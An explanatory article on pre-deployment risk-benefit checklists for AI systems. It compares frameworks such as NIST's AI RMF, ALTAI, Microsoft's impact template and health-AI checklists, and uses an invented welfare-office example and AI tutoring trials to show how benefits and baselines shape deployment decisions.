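# Checklists for weighing the risks and benefits of AI systems before deployment

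## What a risk-benefit checklist is and which decision it serves

A risk-benefit checklist for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed list of questions that an organization answers about an AI system's expected benefits and harms before using the system. Typical questions cover the system's purpose, who stands to gain or lose from it, how often it makes mistakes, and what safeguards are in place. Many such lists are voluntary, but some are compulsory. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) describes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Canada's federal agencies must complete for their automated decision systems.

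The checklist is usually one part of an AI impact assessment, in which an organization works out and records a system's likely effects on people. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) describe assessments that range from open-ended questionnaires to graded scorecards. Many count as complete once someone has answered every question. Some also call for a review afterwards, such as public comment before an agency goes ahead.

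Much of an assessment happens outside the form. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a 39-page guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is for any organization that develops, provides or uses AI. In the final draft, one of the two main chapters covers procedure: when to assess, who is responsible, what the thresholds are for sensitive and restricted uses, who approves the result, and how the organization monitors the system later. The other covers what to write down, including benefits, harms, failures and foreseeable misuse. The last of five annexes contains a sample template, which most people would recognize as the checklist.

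The organization completes the checklist before the system is in use, which specialists call "ex-ante" assessment, so many of its answers are predictions. According to *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023), assessors often work from prior knowledge, test data and details of the design. These can be good evidence, but they don't come from the office, hospital or school where the system will run.

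### The deployment decision

The checklist serves the deployment decision, which is whether to put a system into use, refuse it, delay it, or allow it under conditions. Delay and conditional approval are common in practice, but the term "go/no-go", which managers often use, leaves them out. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a study of AI in public systems, describes the decision as whether to keep a system in validation, move it to a limited pilot, or consider it for broader deployment.

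Delay differs from refusal because the organization has named something that would reopen the question, such as the result of a pilot. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should pause until the organization can manage the risks sufficiently.

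Conditional permission needs to be equally precise. *AI-GRACE* (2026) sets out a method for assessing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. At the end of an assessment, the organization either authorizes a level of independence and an "operating envelope" (a set of limits within which the agent may act), or withholds authorization. Assessors record any wider use they hope for separately, which makes it harder to mistake a plan for permission.

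The developer who builds a system and the deployer who uses it on or for other people usually both face a decision of this kind. One organization can be both, but often a company sells a system to an agency or another company. NIST points out that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not recognize that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The two can therefore answer the same question differently in good faith. A developer's finding that a model is accurate enough to sell does not settle whether a particular deployer should use it. The people the system affects are a third group, and they may never use it or know that it exists.

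### Reminding, prompting and deciding

Organizations use checklists to remind people of steps they already know, to prompt them to consider harms they have missed, and to determine whether to deploy a system.

The simplest use of a checklist is to remind people of a step they might skip. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contains a readiness list for companies that want to put AI agents into core business processes. One item is whether the company has a system for recording the agent's reasoning steps, tool use and observations, because engineers cannot trace a failure later without those records. Few engineers would dispute their value, but a busy team may put off setting up the system. Such an item works if it is short and has a clear answer, and a researcher could test it by comparing how often teams skip the step with and without the list.

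Prompting is less clear-cut because there is no fixed set of right answers to check off. In the checklist annexed to *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), for example, reviewers of a project identify the individuals or groups whom the AI system affects, including vulnerable people. The question is useful if reviewers write down somebody they would otherwise have missed. The natural test is to compare the harms people name before and after they see the list.

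To determine a decision, a checklist also needs a rule for turning its answers into an outcome, such as a threshold, a total score, or a single answer that blocks deployment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) comes close with a rubric that assessors use to grade whether a system's positive impacts outweigh its negative ones. The lowest grade is for a system whose benefits do not outweigh its harms, the next is for a team that has named some harms and benefits without a full analysis, and the highest requires a full assessment showing that the benefits outweigh the harms. The scale therefore mixes how good the system is with how thoroughly the team has assessed it, and an organization would have to separate the two before using the grade to decide whether to deploy.

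Testing whether a list leads to good decisions is also the hardest of the three tests. It requires knowing whether the systems that passed turned out better than those the organization would have chosen without the list, but there is no record of what a refused system would have done.

A checklist that does one job well may still fail at another. A team may run every test and still deploy a system that did badly on them. It may think of many possible harms without knowing how to weigh them against the benefits. Or it may follow a strict rule about the harms on the form and miss the one that matters because no question on the form covers it.

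The same caution applies to the evidence. Johnson and Heidari gave impact assessment forms to 38 students in a role-playing exercise. Only one form had a question about children under 18, and several of the students who used it raised concerns about children, which suggests that the question prompted them. But the products were imaginary and the researchers measured what the students thought about them, so the exercise cannot show whether the forms lead to better deployment decisions. *Beyond Model Readiness* comes closer to real decisions. It describes two public-sector cases in which practical matters, such as access to data and coordination between agencies, affected how far a project went. Those matters could have affected the projects with or without a written framework, so the cases support asking about them more than they support using a written framework to do so.

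A checklist also may not be able to make the decision on its own. Michael Madaio and three colleagues at Microsoft Research worked with practitioners to design a checklist for fairness in AI. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarizes their view that a procedure alone cannot overcome conflicts between values. If two groups disagree about whether faster service is worth some loss of privacy, a question on a form can reveal the disagreement, but someone still has to settle it.

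### From environmental statements to AI questionnaires

The impact assessment comes from environmental policy. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a statement of the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes environmental assessment as the model for later kinds, including privacy impact assessments and the human rights assessments that the United Nations set out in its 2011 principles for business.

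In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) recounts that they modeled these assessments on environmental statements, partly because such statements had helped the public and outside experts engage with complicated technical questions.

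That access may have mattered more than the paperwork. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from environmental assessment that who a law makes accountable to whom matters more than what it requires the documents to contain. Under NEPA, community advocates sued regulatory agencies, and new public-interest organizations formed to bring cases. They did not win every ruling, but the law gave them a basis for making demands. An AI checklist modeled on the environmental impact statement lacks the more powerful part of that system if people have no right to challenge it.

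Lists written specifically for AI began to appear in numbers around 2019. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) selected 16 frameworks in practical use from a search in November 2022. Three were first released in 2018 and three in 2019, including Canada's questionnaire and the first version of the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary European self-assessment. Seven were first released in 2022, among them Microsoft's template and a draft of the NIST framework. Government bodies published nine of the 16. The search left out academic proposals and more general guidance, so it shows when lists appeared better than it shows how many there were. Xia and colleagues noted that it was unclear how well the frameworks assess or reduce risk.

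### The question of whether to deploy at all

A team can fill in a long risk form without considering whether to drop the project. The NIST framework includes an explicit question about whether to do so. NIST released the framework for voluntary use on January 26, 2023, and its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, now carries a notice that a revision is under way.

The framework has four functions. GOVERN covers policies and responsibilities, MAP covers the setting and the likely impacts, MEASURE covers testing and monitoring, and MANAGE covers what the organization does about the risks it has found. NIST divides the four into 72 numbered items. The first item under MANAGE is to determine whether the system achieves its intended purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed."

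Whether an AI system works as intended and whether it should be deployed are separate questions. A system can do what its buyer wanted and still do more harm than good, or do it less well than a cheaper method would. *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, warns that AI may not be the right solution for a given task, and describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice.

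An organization that follows the framework in its usual order makes the deployment decision twice. It makes an initial go/no-go decision after MAP, when it knows the setting and the likely effects but may have few measurements, and revisits it under MANAGE, when it has test results. For the initial decision, NIST's *Map*, another Playbook chapter, recommends considering alternatives without AI, including mostly manual ones, and setting a maximum level of risk above which the organization will not deploy. If working out the risks is prohibitively difficult, the organization may consider a "no-go" for that reason alone. Go/no-go decisions can consider stakeholders' views but should remain independent of stakeholders' financial or reputational interests.

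The NIST framework leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept, subject to law and the norms of its sector. When good qualities such as accuracy and privacy conflict, NIST says that analysis can reveal the trade-off but cannot determine how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake in the setting. NIST also states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist," so an organization that wants one has to write the questions and set the limits itself. NIST offered no evidence that the framework improves results and left that evaluation to future work.

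The baseline for measuring both the benefits and the harms of an AI system is what would happen without it. An error rate means little without a baseline, because the same rate may be better than that of one office's staff and worse than that of another's. NIST considers a baseline of this kind necessary for any system that supplements or replaces human work, but acknowledges that it is hard to standardize because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

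Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. An organization can reduce, avoid or accept a risk, or transfer it, for example through insurance or a contract. In the Playbook, NIST counts both accepted and transferred risks as residual. This is sensible because insurance changes who pays for a mistake but doesn't stop the mistake from harming someone.

### An invented example: the benefits office

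Suppose that a public office decides who receives a welfare benefit. The office and its figures are invented.

- The office handles 100,000 applications a year.
- Caseworkers now decide the applications alone, and they decide 6% of them wrongly. Some of the people they refuse qualify for the benefit, and some of the people they approve do not.
- A software company offers the office a model that recommends a decision on each application. The recommendation is wrong in 8% of cases.
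- If the office accepts the offer, a caseworker will review each recommendation and make the final decision.

The company is the developer and the office is the deployer. The caseworkers use the model, and its results affect the applicants. The baseline is the caseworkers' work without the model, in which 6% of decisions are wrong. The review is a safeguard, and the residual risk includes wrong decisions that still reach applicants after the review.

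The difference between 8% and 6% doesn't by itself justify rejecting the model, because the 8% describes its recommendations before review and the 6% describes final decisions. To estimate the error rate of final decisions made with the model, the office needs the catch rate, which is the share of the model's wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. It also needs to know how often caseworkers overrule a correct recommendation, how much time the model saves, and whether the remaining mistakes affect the same applicants as before.

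The head of the office can adopt the model for all applications, reject it, or postpone the decision until a trial has measured the catch rate. She can also allow the model with conditions, such as using it only for simple applications or requiring a caseworker to read the whole file before refusing anyone.

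## Choosing and wording the questions

Governments, companies and researchers have published many lists of questions, so the head of the benefits office doesn't have to write hers from scratch. Five of these lists differ enough to show her options.

The shortest checklist is the National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026), seven questions from an Australian government body for organizations considering a use of AI. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020), has more than 100 questions. Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template (2022) is a form for teams building an AI system. *Responsible AI Question Bank*, by Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has 245 questions for organizations to select from. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist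 (RAIC) for Health AI Responsible AI Checkpoint Two* (2024) is one of four checklists that cover a medical AI system from the first plan to routine use in US health care.

| Publisher | Length | Form of answer | Evidence | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre | 7 questions | Yes or no | None | Before writing a business case |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | More than 100 questions under seven requirements | Mostly yes or no | None required | During development, purchase or use |
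| Microsoft | 17 pages, with eight questions repeated for each use | Mostly open text, some multiple choice | Written explanations, optional links | Before development, then yearly and at each new use or release stage |
| Lee and colleagues | 245 questions on three levels | Mostly yes or no | Recommended, with metrics for a smaller set | Each question has its own stage |
| Coalition for Health AI | Four lists, including 56 questions after a pilot and 60 after full deployment | Yes, no, partial or not applicable | An explanation and a document for each answer | At four checkpoints |

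### Where the questions come from

ALTAI began as a chapter in the ethics guidelines published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group, which the European Commission had set up in 2018. The Commission piloted the list from June to December 2019, gathering comments through 50 in-depth interviews with selected companies, two public questionnaires (one for technical readers and one for everyone else) and an online forum. The expert group published the final list on July 17, 2020.

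The list has a section for each of seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

ALTAI covers overreliance under human agency and effects on democracy under societal well-being. Organizations can leave out questions or add their own. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, an online version turns the answers into recommendations and a chart of how well the organization thinks it meets each requirement. Only the organization sees the results. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a format for individual software projects, similarly warns that an assessment cannot certify that a system is completely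 safe or fair.

Lee and colleagues built their question bank by extracting 382 questions from five frameworks, including ALTAI, Microsoft's template, Canada's questionnaire and the NIST framework, and merging those that overlapped. They later added 10 questions based on the EU AI Act and 22 based on an ISO management standard. The bank has 57 questions on accountability but only four on contestability, which is people's ability to challenge an AI decision. This imbalance reflects the sources, because most of the frameworks had little on contestability, while the ISO standard had a great deal on management. An organization that selects questions in proportion to the bank would copy the imbalance.

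For the Coalition for Health AI's checklists, expert groups drafted the items and sent them to the wider membership in a survey. An item was included if at least half of the respondents rated it "Extremely Important" or if it was judged so in a second round of discussion.

These methods show which questions experts and users consider important, but not whether the answers predict how a system will perform. Agreement between lists is weak evidence of this, because the people who write them borrow from one another.

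### Process questions and outcome questions

A process question, such as "Did you test the model on real applications?", is about whether someone took a step, while an outcome question, such as "How often was it wrong?", is about what happens when people use the system. Answering an outcome question requires a measurement.

Roughly three quarters of ALTAI's questions take the form "Did you...?", and hardly any call for a number. The health checklists also focus mostly on plans and procedures, but include some questions about outcomes. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI Responsible AI Checkpoint Three* (2024), for use after deployment, has an item on whether error rates have improved since the system was introduced. An item in the pilot checklist covers only whether the team has quantified the clinical outcome, so a team could truthfully answer yes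 even if patients did worse.

ALTAI asks whether the organization has "a proper procedure for handling" results with a low confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely its result is to be right. The benefits office could rewrite the question to ask about outcomes: "In the trial, how many of the model's wrong recommendations had a low confidence score, and how many of those did caseworkers correct?"

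Suppose the trial covers 1,000 applications and the model is wrong on 80. Of those 80 recommendations, 50 have a low score and go to a second caseworker, who corrects 45. The other 30 have high scores and receive only the ordinary review. ALTAI's question can reveal that an office has no procedure, but this office has one that works well on the cases that reach it, so it can answer yes. Answering the rewritten question can show the office that its procedure misses more than a third of the errors.

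The other ALTAI question is whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. An outcome version would be: "In a drill, how long did staff take to stop the system and return to deciding applications by hand, and how many applications were waiting by then?" A yes to the original question shows that a button or procedure exists, but a drill could show that nobody on duty has the authority to use it, or that the office no longer has enough caseworkers to manage without the model. The office receives about 400 applications each working day, so even a two-day interruption would leave about 800 people waiting.

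Process questions are still useful because a team can answer them before it has any data, and a "no" usually makes clear what to do next. They also cover rare events that a trial is unlikely to catch. If 300 trial cases pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. (The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of cases.) At the benefits office, that rate would affect 1,000 applications a year. The question about a stop button is therefore worth keeping even if nobody needed one during the trial.

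Adding a number to a process question doesn't necessarily turn it into an outcome question. Lee and colleagues attached metrics to the questions in a version of the question bank for investors. They paired a question on whether a company has a system for reporting serious AI incidents with the number of incidents it has reported to outsiders. A high number could mean that the company has many incidents or that it reports them honestly. Another metric, the percentage of AI roles that the company has defined, measures paperwork more precisely but doesn't measure outcomes.

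The same distinction applies to certificates. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) traces the certification to guidance that the commission wrote with the Coalition for Health AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the program assesses an organization's governance and does not certify individual AI products or uses. A hospital could therefore hold the certificate while using a model that performs badly.

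### Short or long

The seven Australian questions are about whether the system:

- handles personal, sensitive or confidential information
- deals with users directly and with considerable freedom in how it responds
- acts on its own at scale, or would be hard to stop
- affects decisions about vulnerable or marginalized people
- operates in a regulated area or can have legal effects on people
- could cause harm that is hard to contest, reverse or put right
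- has many purposes, or is easy to adapt to new ones

If every answer is no, the organization follows its normal procedure for adopting AI. If any answer is yes, the use may need stricter control, and the National AI Centre recommends consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning. The exercise produces no score, and the centre describes it as a quick first step that does not replace a full risk assessment.

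The benefits office would answer yes at least three times, because its model handles personal data, affects people on low incomes and helps determine who is eligible for a payment. Answering the seven questions takes a few minutes and is enough to show that the project needs attention from senior managers. The answers can't show whether managers should approve it, because none of the questions is about the project's benefit or how often the model is wrong. Australian government agencies have a longer form, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Artificial intelligence impact assessment tool*, which has 12 sections.

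A long list covers details that a short one leaves out, which matters if people mostly look for the harms a list names. But at five minutes a question, all 245 in the Question Bank would take about 20 hours. When Lee and colleagues tried an early version on eight research projects in 2023, they chose only three to five questions for each of eight ethical principles and held interviews of an hour and a half. Even so, participants sometimes found the number of questions excessive. During one interview, the leader of a drug discovery project realized that the team hadn't considered who would own chemical formulas stored at partner universities. The study had no comparison group, though, so a good conversation without the bank might have uncovered the same problem.

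Their answer to the problem of length is to arrange the questions on three levels, from general to technical:

1. Executives start with whether all users can understand the system's results.
2. Managers go on to whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start.
3. Developers answer whether they looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would work.

An organization can begin with the top-level questions and go deeper where the risk is high. The detailed questions can also serve as a check on the top-level answers, since an executive's confident yes is doubtful if the developers answer no to the questions underneath it. An organization that stops at the top level would miss such contradictions. Xia and colleagues found that many frameworks have unconnected questions, which can make assessment inefficient. Of the 16 frameworks they studied, only ALTAI's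 online version changed later questions based on earlier answers.

For most organizations, it makes sense to apply a short checklist to every proposed use and a long one to the uses that the short one flags. The short checklist has to err on the side of flagging, because a system that passes it by mistake may never get a closer look.

### Yes/no or open text

Yes/no answers are quick to give and easy to compare across projects. They work best when each question covers one thing. In the health checklist for the end of a pilot, one item covers both whether the model is superior to standard care "in terms of benefits, risks, and costs" and whether the team has documented its relative benefit. That item has no correct yes/no answer for a model that reduces errors but costs more. The coalition combined some criteria from different expert groups, and merging questions this way makes a list look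 shorter without reducing the work.

A yes can also be good for some questions and bad for others. In the list for use after deployment, a yes is good for the item on whether there is a mechanism to detect patterns of patient harm, but bad for the item on whether users are disregarding the system or working around it. Counting the yes answers would therefore add successes to failures. Mixing the two kinds of question may discourage people from ticking the same box all the way down, but then the form should mark which answer is worrying.

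Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions risk a "checkbox mentality" and recommend asking for evidence with each answer. In the health checklists, a "Reporter" explains each answer and links to a document, and a "Reviewer" judges whether the evidence is adequate and the criterion met. In the coalition's invented example, about software that predicts asthma attacks in children, one item is whether the team will compare outcomes across social and demographic groups. The Reporter writes that emergency admissions have fallen overall but that Black patients have more admissions than the other groups at the same risk threshold. The Reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks how the team chose the threshold. A yes alone would have been true, since the team did compare the groups, but it would have left out the disparity.

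Microsoft relies mainly on open text. For each intended use, the team lists the people and groups with a stake in the system, then writes down the possible benefits and harms for each of them side by side. This makes it harder to attribute a benefit to "users" when one group gains and another is harmed. Open text also records plans that a yes/no answer would miss. In a completed *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* that New Zealand released under its Official Information Act, the team behind a public chatbot describes a first release on one agency's website and says later versions may have their own website and might speak fluent Māori. Either change could bring in new users and new kinds of error, so a reviewer can see in advance when to reopen the assessment.

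The drawback of open-text answers is that somebody has to read them all. Two teams can describe the same risk so differently that a reviewer can't rank them, and a fluent writer can make a weak case look thorough. Microsoft limits these problems by using fixed options for some questions. On the role of humans, for example, the team picks one of five descriptions, ranging from people who only respond to system alerts to people who must approve every result. A form can use fixed options for facts that reviewers want to compare and keep open text for harms that the form's writers could not foresee.

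### General or specific to a sector

A general checklist lets one organization compare a chatbot with a fraud detector, and it saves each industry from writing its own. But general questions tend to be vague about what counts as success. For example, an assessor may have to consider whether a system is "accurate" without knowing which errors matter most in that field.

The health checklists can be more exact because medicine already has standard care to compare with, and hospitals record "adverse events". They also borrow a risk scale from medical device regulators, and a licensed clinician applies it. The scale combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the part the software plays in the decision. Software that only informs the care of a non-serious condition is in class I, and software that diagnoses or treats a critical one is in class IV. No general checklist could define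 its categories this precisely, but the health checklists have a narrower scope. The coalition, for instance, excludes AI tools for drug discovery.

Xia and colleagues found that most of the 16 frameworks were general and gave little guidance on adapting them. An organization can do some of the adapting itself. The benefits office could take a general list and add questions on how many eligible people it refuses, how long applicants wait for their first payment, and how many refusals are overturned on appeal. It probably has records of these from before the model, which would give it a baseline.

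### One sitting or several stages

Early in a project it is easy to change the design or abandon the idea, but there is little evidence to base those decisions on. In Lee and colleagues' eight projects, teams at an early stage knew little about how accurate their models would be, and participants pointed out that some questions did not apply yet. The researchers then assigned each question to a stage, such as planning, testing or operation.

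The Coalition for Health AI has a separate list for each of four checkpoints: after planning, before a pilot, before full deployment, and during regular monitoring afterwards. The questions on a single topic change as evidence accumulates. Before the pilot, the team checks whether a measure of the clinical outcome will be available; after the pilot, whether it has quantified that outcome; and once the system is in full use, whether error rates have improved. The hospital needs the early questions to plan how to detect harm before patients are exposed, and the later ones to check that it did the measurement it planned.

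Repeated assessment takes a lot of work, and the last two health checklists alone contain 116 questions. Teams may start to copy their old answers. Under Microsoft's lighter arrangement, the team updates the same document at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. Reviews triggered by events matter because a system can change a great deal within a year. For the benefits office, a few outcome questions each month and a full review after any major change would probably be more useful than filling in the whole form every quarter.

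### When the model has no single purpose

Most of these questions assume that the assessor knows what the system is for. Microsoft defines an intended use by who will use the system, for what task and where. This works for software that recommends decisions on benefit applications, but it works badly for a general-purpose language model, because the developer could keep adding rows to the table of intended uses indefinitely. The same model can summarize a medical letter, translate a form, write computer code or advise someone on a divorce.

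Many of the later answers depend on that table. Microsoft's form includes a question on task complexity, which gives a spelling checker as an example of a simple task, autocomplete as a moderate one and writing prose as a complex one. A single language model can do all three, so the question has no single answer for it. Error rates also depend on the task, and how often a model misreads benefit applications is a poor guide to how well it translates letters. The list of people affected has no natural end either.

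The Australian list handles this by treating generality as a warning sign. Its seventh question covers systems with many purposes, including those built on general-purpose language models. This is prudent, but it makes the list less selective now that so many products contain such a model. The National AI Centre gives a restaurant booking chatbot as an example of a use that needs less attention. If that chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, the answer to the seventh question is yes. The chatbot probably also collects names and phone numbers, so the answer to the first question is yes too. An organization that answers yes for all its systems will need to use the other questions to decide which to review first.

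One solution is to assess each use instead of the model. If the benefits office bought a general-purpose model, it could write separate entries for summarizing medical evidence, translating letters and drafting refusals, each with its own users, errors and baseline. Answering Microsoft's eight repeated questions for twelve uses would take 96 answers, so the office would want to group similar uses and start with those that affect payments. It could answer questions that apply to every use, such as those about security and the supplier's testing, just once. Lee and colleagues suggest eight questions for checking a model's supplier, along with documents to request, such as a testing report. Those documents can't replace a trial on the office's own applications.

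The other solution is to limit the permitted uses, so that the checklist again covers a definite set of uses. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* distinguishes three categories. Restricted uses are subject to specific limits. Sensitive uses require notice to the company's Office of Responsible AI and further review. Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. A deployer can draw up similar categories for its own staff.

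A written rule is weak if the software still accepts any request. A caseworker with an open chat window can ask for a summary, which is an approved use, and then ask whether to refuse the applicant, which is a use the office hasn't assessed. The office could instead replace the chat window with a button that summarizes a file. But caseworkers would then be unable to discover other useful things to do with the model, and some might turn to chatbots on their own phones, so the office also needs to watch for uses outside the limits. The Coalition for Health AI includes periodic audits for "off-label" use, a term from medicine for giving a drug for a purpose that regulators have not approved. If an audit finds that caseworkers keep using the model for something outside the list, the office can assess that use and permit it, or change the software to prevent it.

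## Asking what the benefit is and compared with what

Once the benefits office has settled on a list of permitted uses, it must then work out what each one would achieve. Most checklists offer little help with this. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) drew up a typical assessment report, based on the structure that an earlier review had found across 38 assessment methods. It had sections on the intended use, the risks and measures to reduce them, but none on benefits. The risks came under six headings, from human rights to the environment.

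Some forms include benefits. Microsoft's template has teams write benefits next to the harms, and US federal agencies' assessments have an item on expected benefit. But a form may devote pages to harm and a single line to benefit.

A checklist may cover only harms partly because whoever proposes a system has usually already argued for it in a business case, and the checklist serves as a counterweight. But the people who write business cases tend to want the project, and they mostly count gains to their own organization. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch warn that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's public benefit "at face value" and start planning how to use a system before deciding whether to use it at all. An organization that examines only the harms also cannot tell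 whether they are worth accepting.

### A template with a benefits section

Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs designed a template with a separate section for benefits. They and two compliance experts first sorted passages from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and an ISO management standard into topics. They then revised the template over several rounds of half-hour sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, and stopped at the fifth version, when no new problems were coming up.

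In the benefits section, a team first summarizes the direct and indirect advantages for users, organizations and society. It then lists benefits that come from the system's technical capabilities, from people's interaction with it, and from its wider effects. The risks section uses the same three groups, so a reader can compare benefits with risks.

To test the template, the researchers filled it in for an app that helps people in meetings. Five compliance experts and eight practitioners from the company that developed the app read this report and a version in the typical format, which had much the same content but no list of benefits. They rated the new report as more complete, with broader coverage, and found both easy to use. The researchers had changed several things at once, so the ratings don't show how much the benefits section contributed. The study also didn't test whether the section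 leads to more accurate claims or better decisions.

The template also requires more detail about risks than about benefits. The team enters a likelihood and severity for each risk, but there are no matching fields for the likelihood and size of each benefit. A team could therefore write "saves time" without estimating how much time or saying what the app would replace.

### The questions a benefit claim must answer

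A claim of benefit is specific enough to check once it answers six questions. For the model at the benefits office, they would be:

- **What is gained?** "Greater efficiency" is too vague to test, but "ten minutes less work on each application" is a claim that a trial could prove wrong.
- **Who gains it?** The office gains if caseworkers spend less time on each file. Applicants gain only if they get their decisions sooner or the decisions are more often right.
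- **How will the office measure it?** Caseworkers' impressions are cheap to collect, but people can feel faster without being faster. Timing the work and rechecking a sample of decisions would be better evidence.
- **What is the baseline?** Besides the caseworkers' present work, the office could compare the model with a simpler application form or with ordinary software.
- **What does it cost?** The price includes the license, training, the time that caseworkers spend reviewing recommendations, and any new errors.
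- **What is lost by not deploying?** Caseworkers now decide about 6,000 applications a year wrongly. If the office rejects a model that would have prevented some of those errors, the applicants bear the cost.

The last question matters because a form that covers only harm makes refusal look harmless. A salesperson can exploit the question, though, by presenting the current system as the only alternative. The office should compare the model with the best other use of the same money, which might be hiring more caseworkers.

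NIST recommends writing down a system's task, minimum functionality and benefits early, so that the organization can judge whether the project is useful enough to pursue. It also suggests that teams learn how to evaluate scientific claims about AI performance and benefits before they start designing a system.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Some of the best evidence on how much these questions matter comes from education, where researchers have run randomized trials of AI tutors in ordinary classes. They usually report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of about 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to roughly the 60th percentile.

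*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a study of schools in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) is a study of courses at the University of Maryland.

| Trial | Students | How they could use AI | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
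| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 students in 48 classes, over eight weeks | In pairs, in half of their math lessons, on work their teacher had planned | Standard math lessons | Math scores up 0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students in remedial math at 18 middle schools, over two years | Through a chat window beside their practice problems | Usual remedial sessions, many with other software | Math scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
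| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors, over one semester | Through an optional assistant on the course website | The same or similar courses without the assistant | Final grades down 0.37 SD among sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts, and led a class discussion after the students worked with Google's Gemini model. About 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for, and students mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations. An outside company wrote and ran the tests, which matters because Google was evaluating its own product. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

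The gain also varied with students' starting math skills, rising by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation. On those figures, a student who began one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. Google and Fab AI wrote that the program was "not a technological fix" and that the teachers' contribution was as essential as the model's. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial.

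Students in Tennessee practiced on Khan Academy, a free learning site, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that gives hints instead of answers. Nearly all tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tutor is ready for a keen student but "most students don't use it that way."

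The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Grades fell by 0.29 SD across all courses, though that estimate was less certain than the one for sections of the same course. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college. But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If the whole effect came from those students, they would have had to lose about 1.9 SD on average, which is hard to believe. The assistant may have affected classes in other ways, such as by changing how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. The university has good reason not to expect higher grades from offering the assistant in this way, but weaker evidence that the assistant itself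 did harm.

Most of the Maryland instructors also left the assistant in its default mode, which gives direct answers, and only two ended the semester with the tutoring mode switched on. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. The trial measured learning mostly with supervised, handwritten exams, which are a safer measure than homework because students can use AI to hand in better homework without learning more.

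These trials involved different models, countries and age groups, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Oreopoulos and Low summarize an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that offers a cleaner comparison. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. Limiting the same model to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. A benefit claim should therefore state who uses the model, for what and with what limits.

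### How the baseline changes the answer

The baseline in Tennessee was whatever the schools were already doing. In their ordinary remedial sessions, four of the 18 schools used no practice software, four used only software and ten used a mixture. This comparison suits a school district deciding whether to replace its current sessions. It can't show what the AI added, because the program also changed the practice software and how students worked through it.

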